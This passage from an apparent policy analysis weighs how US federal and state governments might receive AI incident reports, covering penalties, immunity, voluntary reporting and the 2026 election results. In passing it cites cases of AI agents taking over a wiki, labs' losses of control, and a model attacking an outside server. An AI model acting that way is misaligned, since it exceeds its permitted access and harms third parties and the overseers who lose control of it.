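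Federal expertise isn't guaranteed, though. The center's director left in July after three months in the job. If one federal office were the only recipient of reports and lost its staff or its interest in the subject, no state could make up for it.

Political independence is the strongest reason to keep the states involved. Under Anthropic's draft, reports would go to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026. A lab that had quarrelled with an administration might fear that officials would use an honest report as an excuse to punish it, while a lab on good terms with the White House might expect officials to ignore its reports. Wiblin raised a similar worry about the power to stop a dangerous model. He suggested leaving that power with states, or at least letting state attorneys general go to the federal court as well.

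State officials have political interests too. Newsom may run for president, and California depends on tax revenue from AI companies. Having several recipients helps because they are unlikely to share the same interests at the same time.

At the panel Keith covered, Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. Both positions are compatible with a federal duty to send each report to a federal office and to the states that want a copy. This would keep most of the benefits of central expertise, and a state could still act if the federal government did not. The main drawback is security, since every extra copy of a report on an unfixed flaw could be stolen. States could reduce that risk by receiving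 a short notice first and asking for technical details only if they needed them.

Congress would also have to keep the rules from becoming outdated. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on new state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act's rule-making powers, which Bullock described as very strong, might help if they let an agency update the definition of an incident. Under Anthropic's draft, which has almost no such powers, Congress might have to pass another law each time the definition needed updating.

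### Penalties or immunity

The case for voluntary reporting is that companies will admit more if they don't expect punishment. Anthropic itself told the government about its visa applications. But OpenAI did not disclose its agents' takeover of the German wiki until outside researchers had found it. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reports.

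Immunity might persuade companies to volunteer more. The aviation regulator can promise people who report protection from what they fear, but a federal office receiving reports from labs could not promise them protection from lawsuits such as Bonta's or a customer's. Congress could, but only by limiting those suits. Real immunity would therefore be a second form of preemption, and probably a more controversial one, because it would weaken general consumer-protection laws as well as AI laws. Anthropic's draft doesn't go this far. Cimino said it preserves state common law on liability, so a company's report to the Commerce Department might still help someone sue the company.

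A narrower protection could stop authorities from using the report as evidence but still let them use the underlying logs. If such a rule had covered an OpenAI report on its losses of control, Bonta could not have cited the report in court, but he could still have subpoenaed the records behind it. Legislators would have to word the rule carefully, or a company under investigation could put damaging facts in a report to keep them out of court. They could borrow limits from the aviation programme, such as its time limit for reports.

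Penalties give a company a reason to report an event that clearly qualifies, but they do little when the company can plausibly say that it doesn't. A heavier fine might even lead lawyers to argue harder for a narrow reading of the reporting rule. Penalties therefore suit events that an engineer can identify without knowing a model's motives, such as an attack on an outside computer. A company should be penalized for failing to report such an event, not for the event itself.

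Near misses inside a lab are better suited to voluntary reports with limited protection, at least until authorities know which ones matter. Combining mandatory and voluntary reporting seems better than choosing one. The main risk is that a company would put a serious incident in the voluntary category, so an authority would need the power to reclassify it and demand a full report.

A 48-hour deadline may give a company enough time to establish that a model attacked someone else's server, but not to explain why. If California adopts the deadline, it should let companies send an incomplete report first and then require a fuller one, as the EU Code of Practice does.

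### What the November elections change

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will decide which bills get hearings when the new Congress meets in January 2027. This makes a federal law that simply removes state reporting duties much less likely. Even the previous Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

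A strong federal duty is not certain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan interest in AI safety rules, but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the parties will share power.

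A bill with floor preemption may satisfy most Democrats, but it offers Republicans and the industry less of the uniformity they want. If Trahan restores stronger preemption to win Republican votes, she may lose members who want to protect the laws of California, New York and Illinois. One possible compromise would set a single federal deadline and form but let states require reports on more kinds of incident.

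Congressional investigations could bring results sooner than legislation. Democrats, in the minority, could only write letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic for their logs, but from January Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Maggie Hassan, who will lead the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents when they occur. But Congress would still choose which incidents to ask about, mostly from those it had already heard of.

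States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. If some of those states pass reporting laws in 2027, developers will have more reason to accept a federal standard, and Congress will have more state laws to consider displacing.
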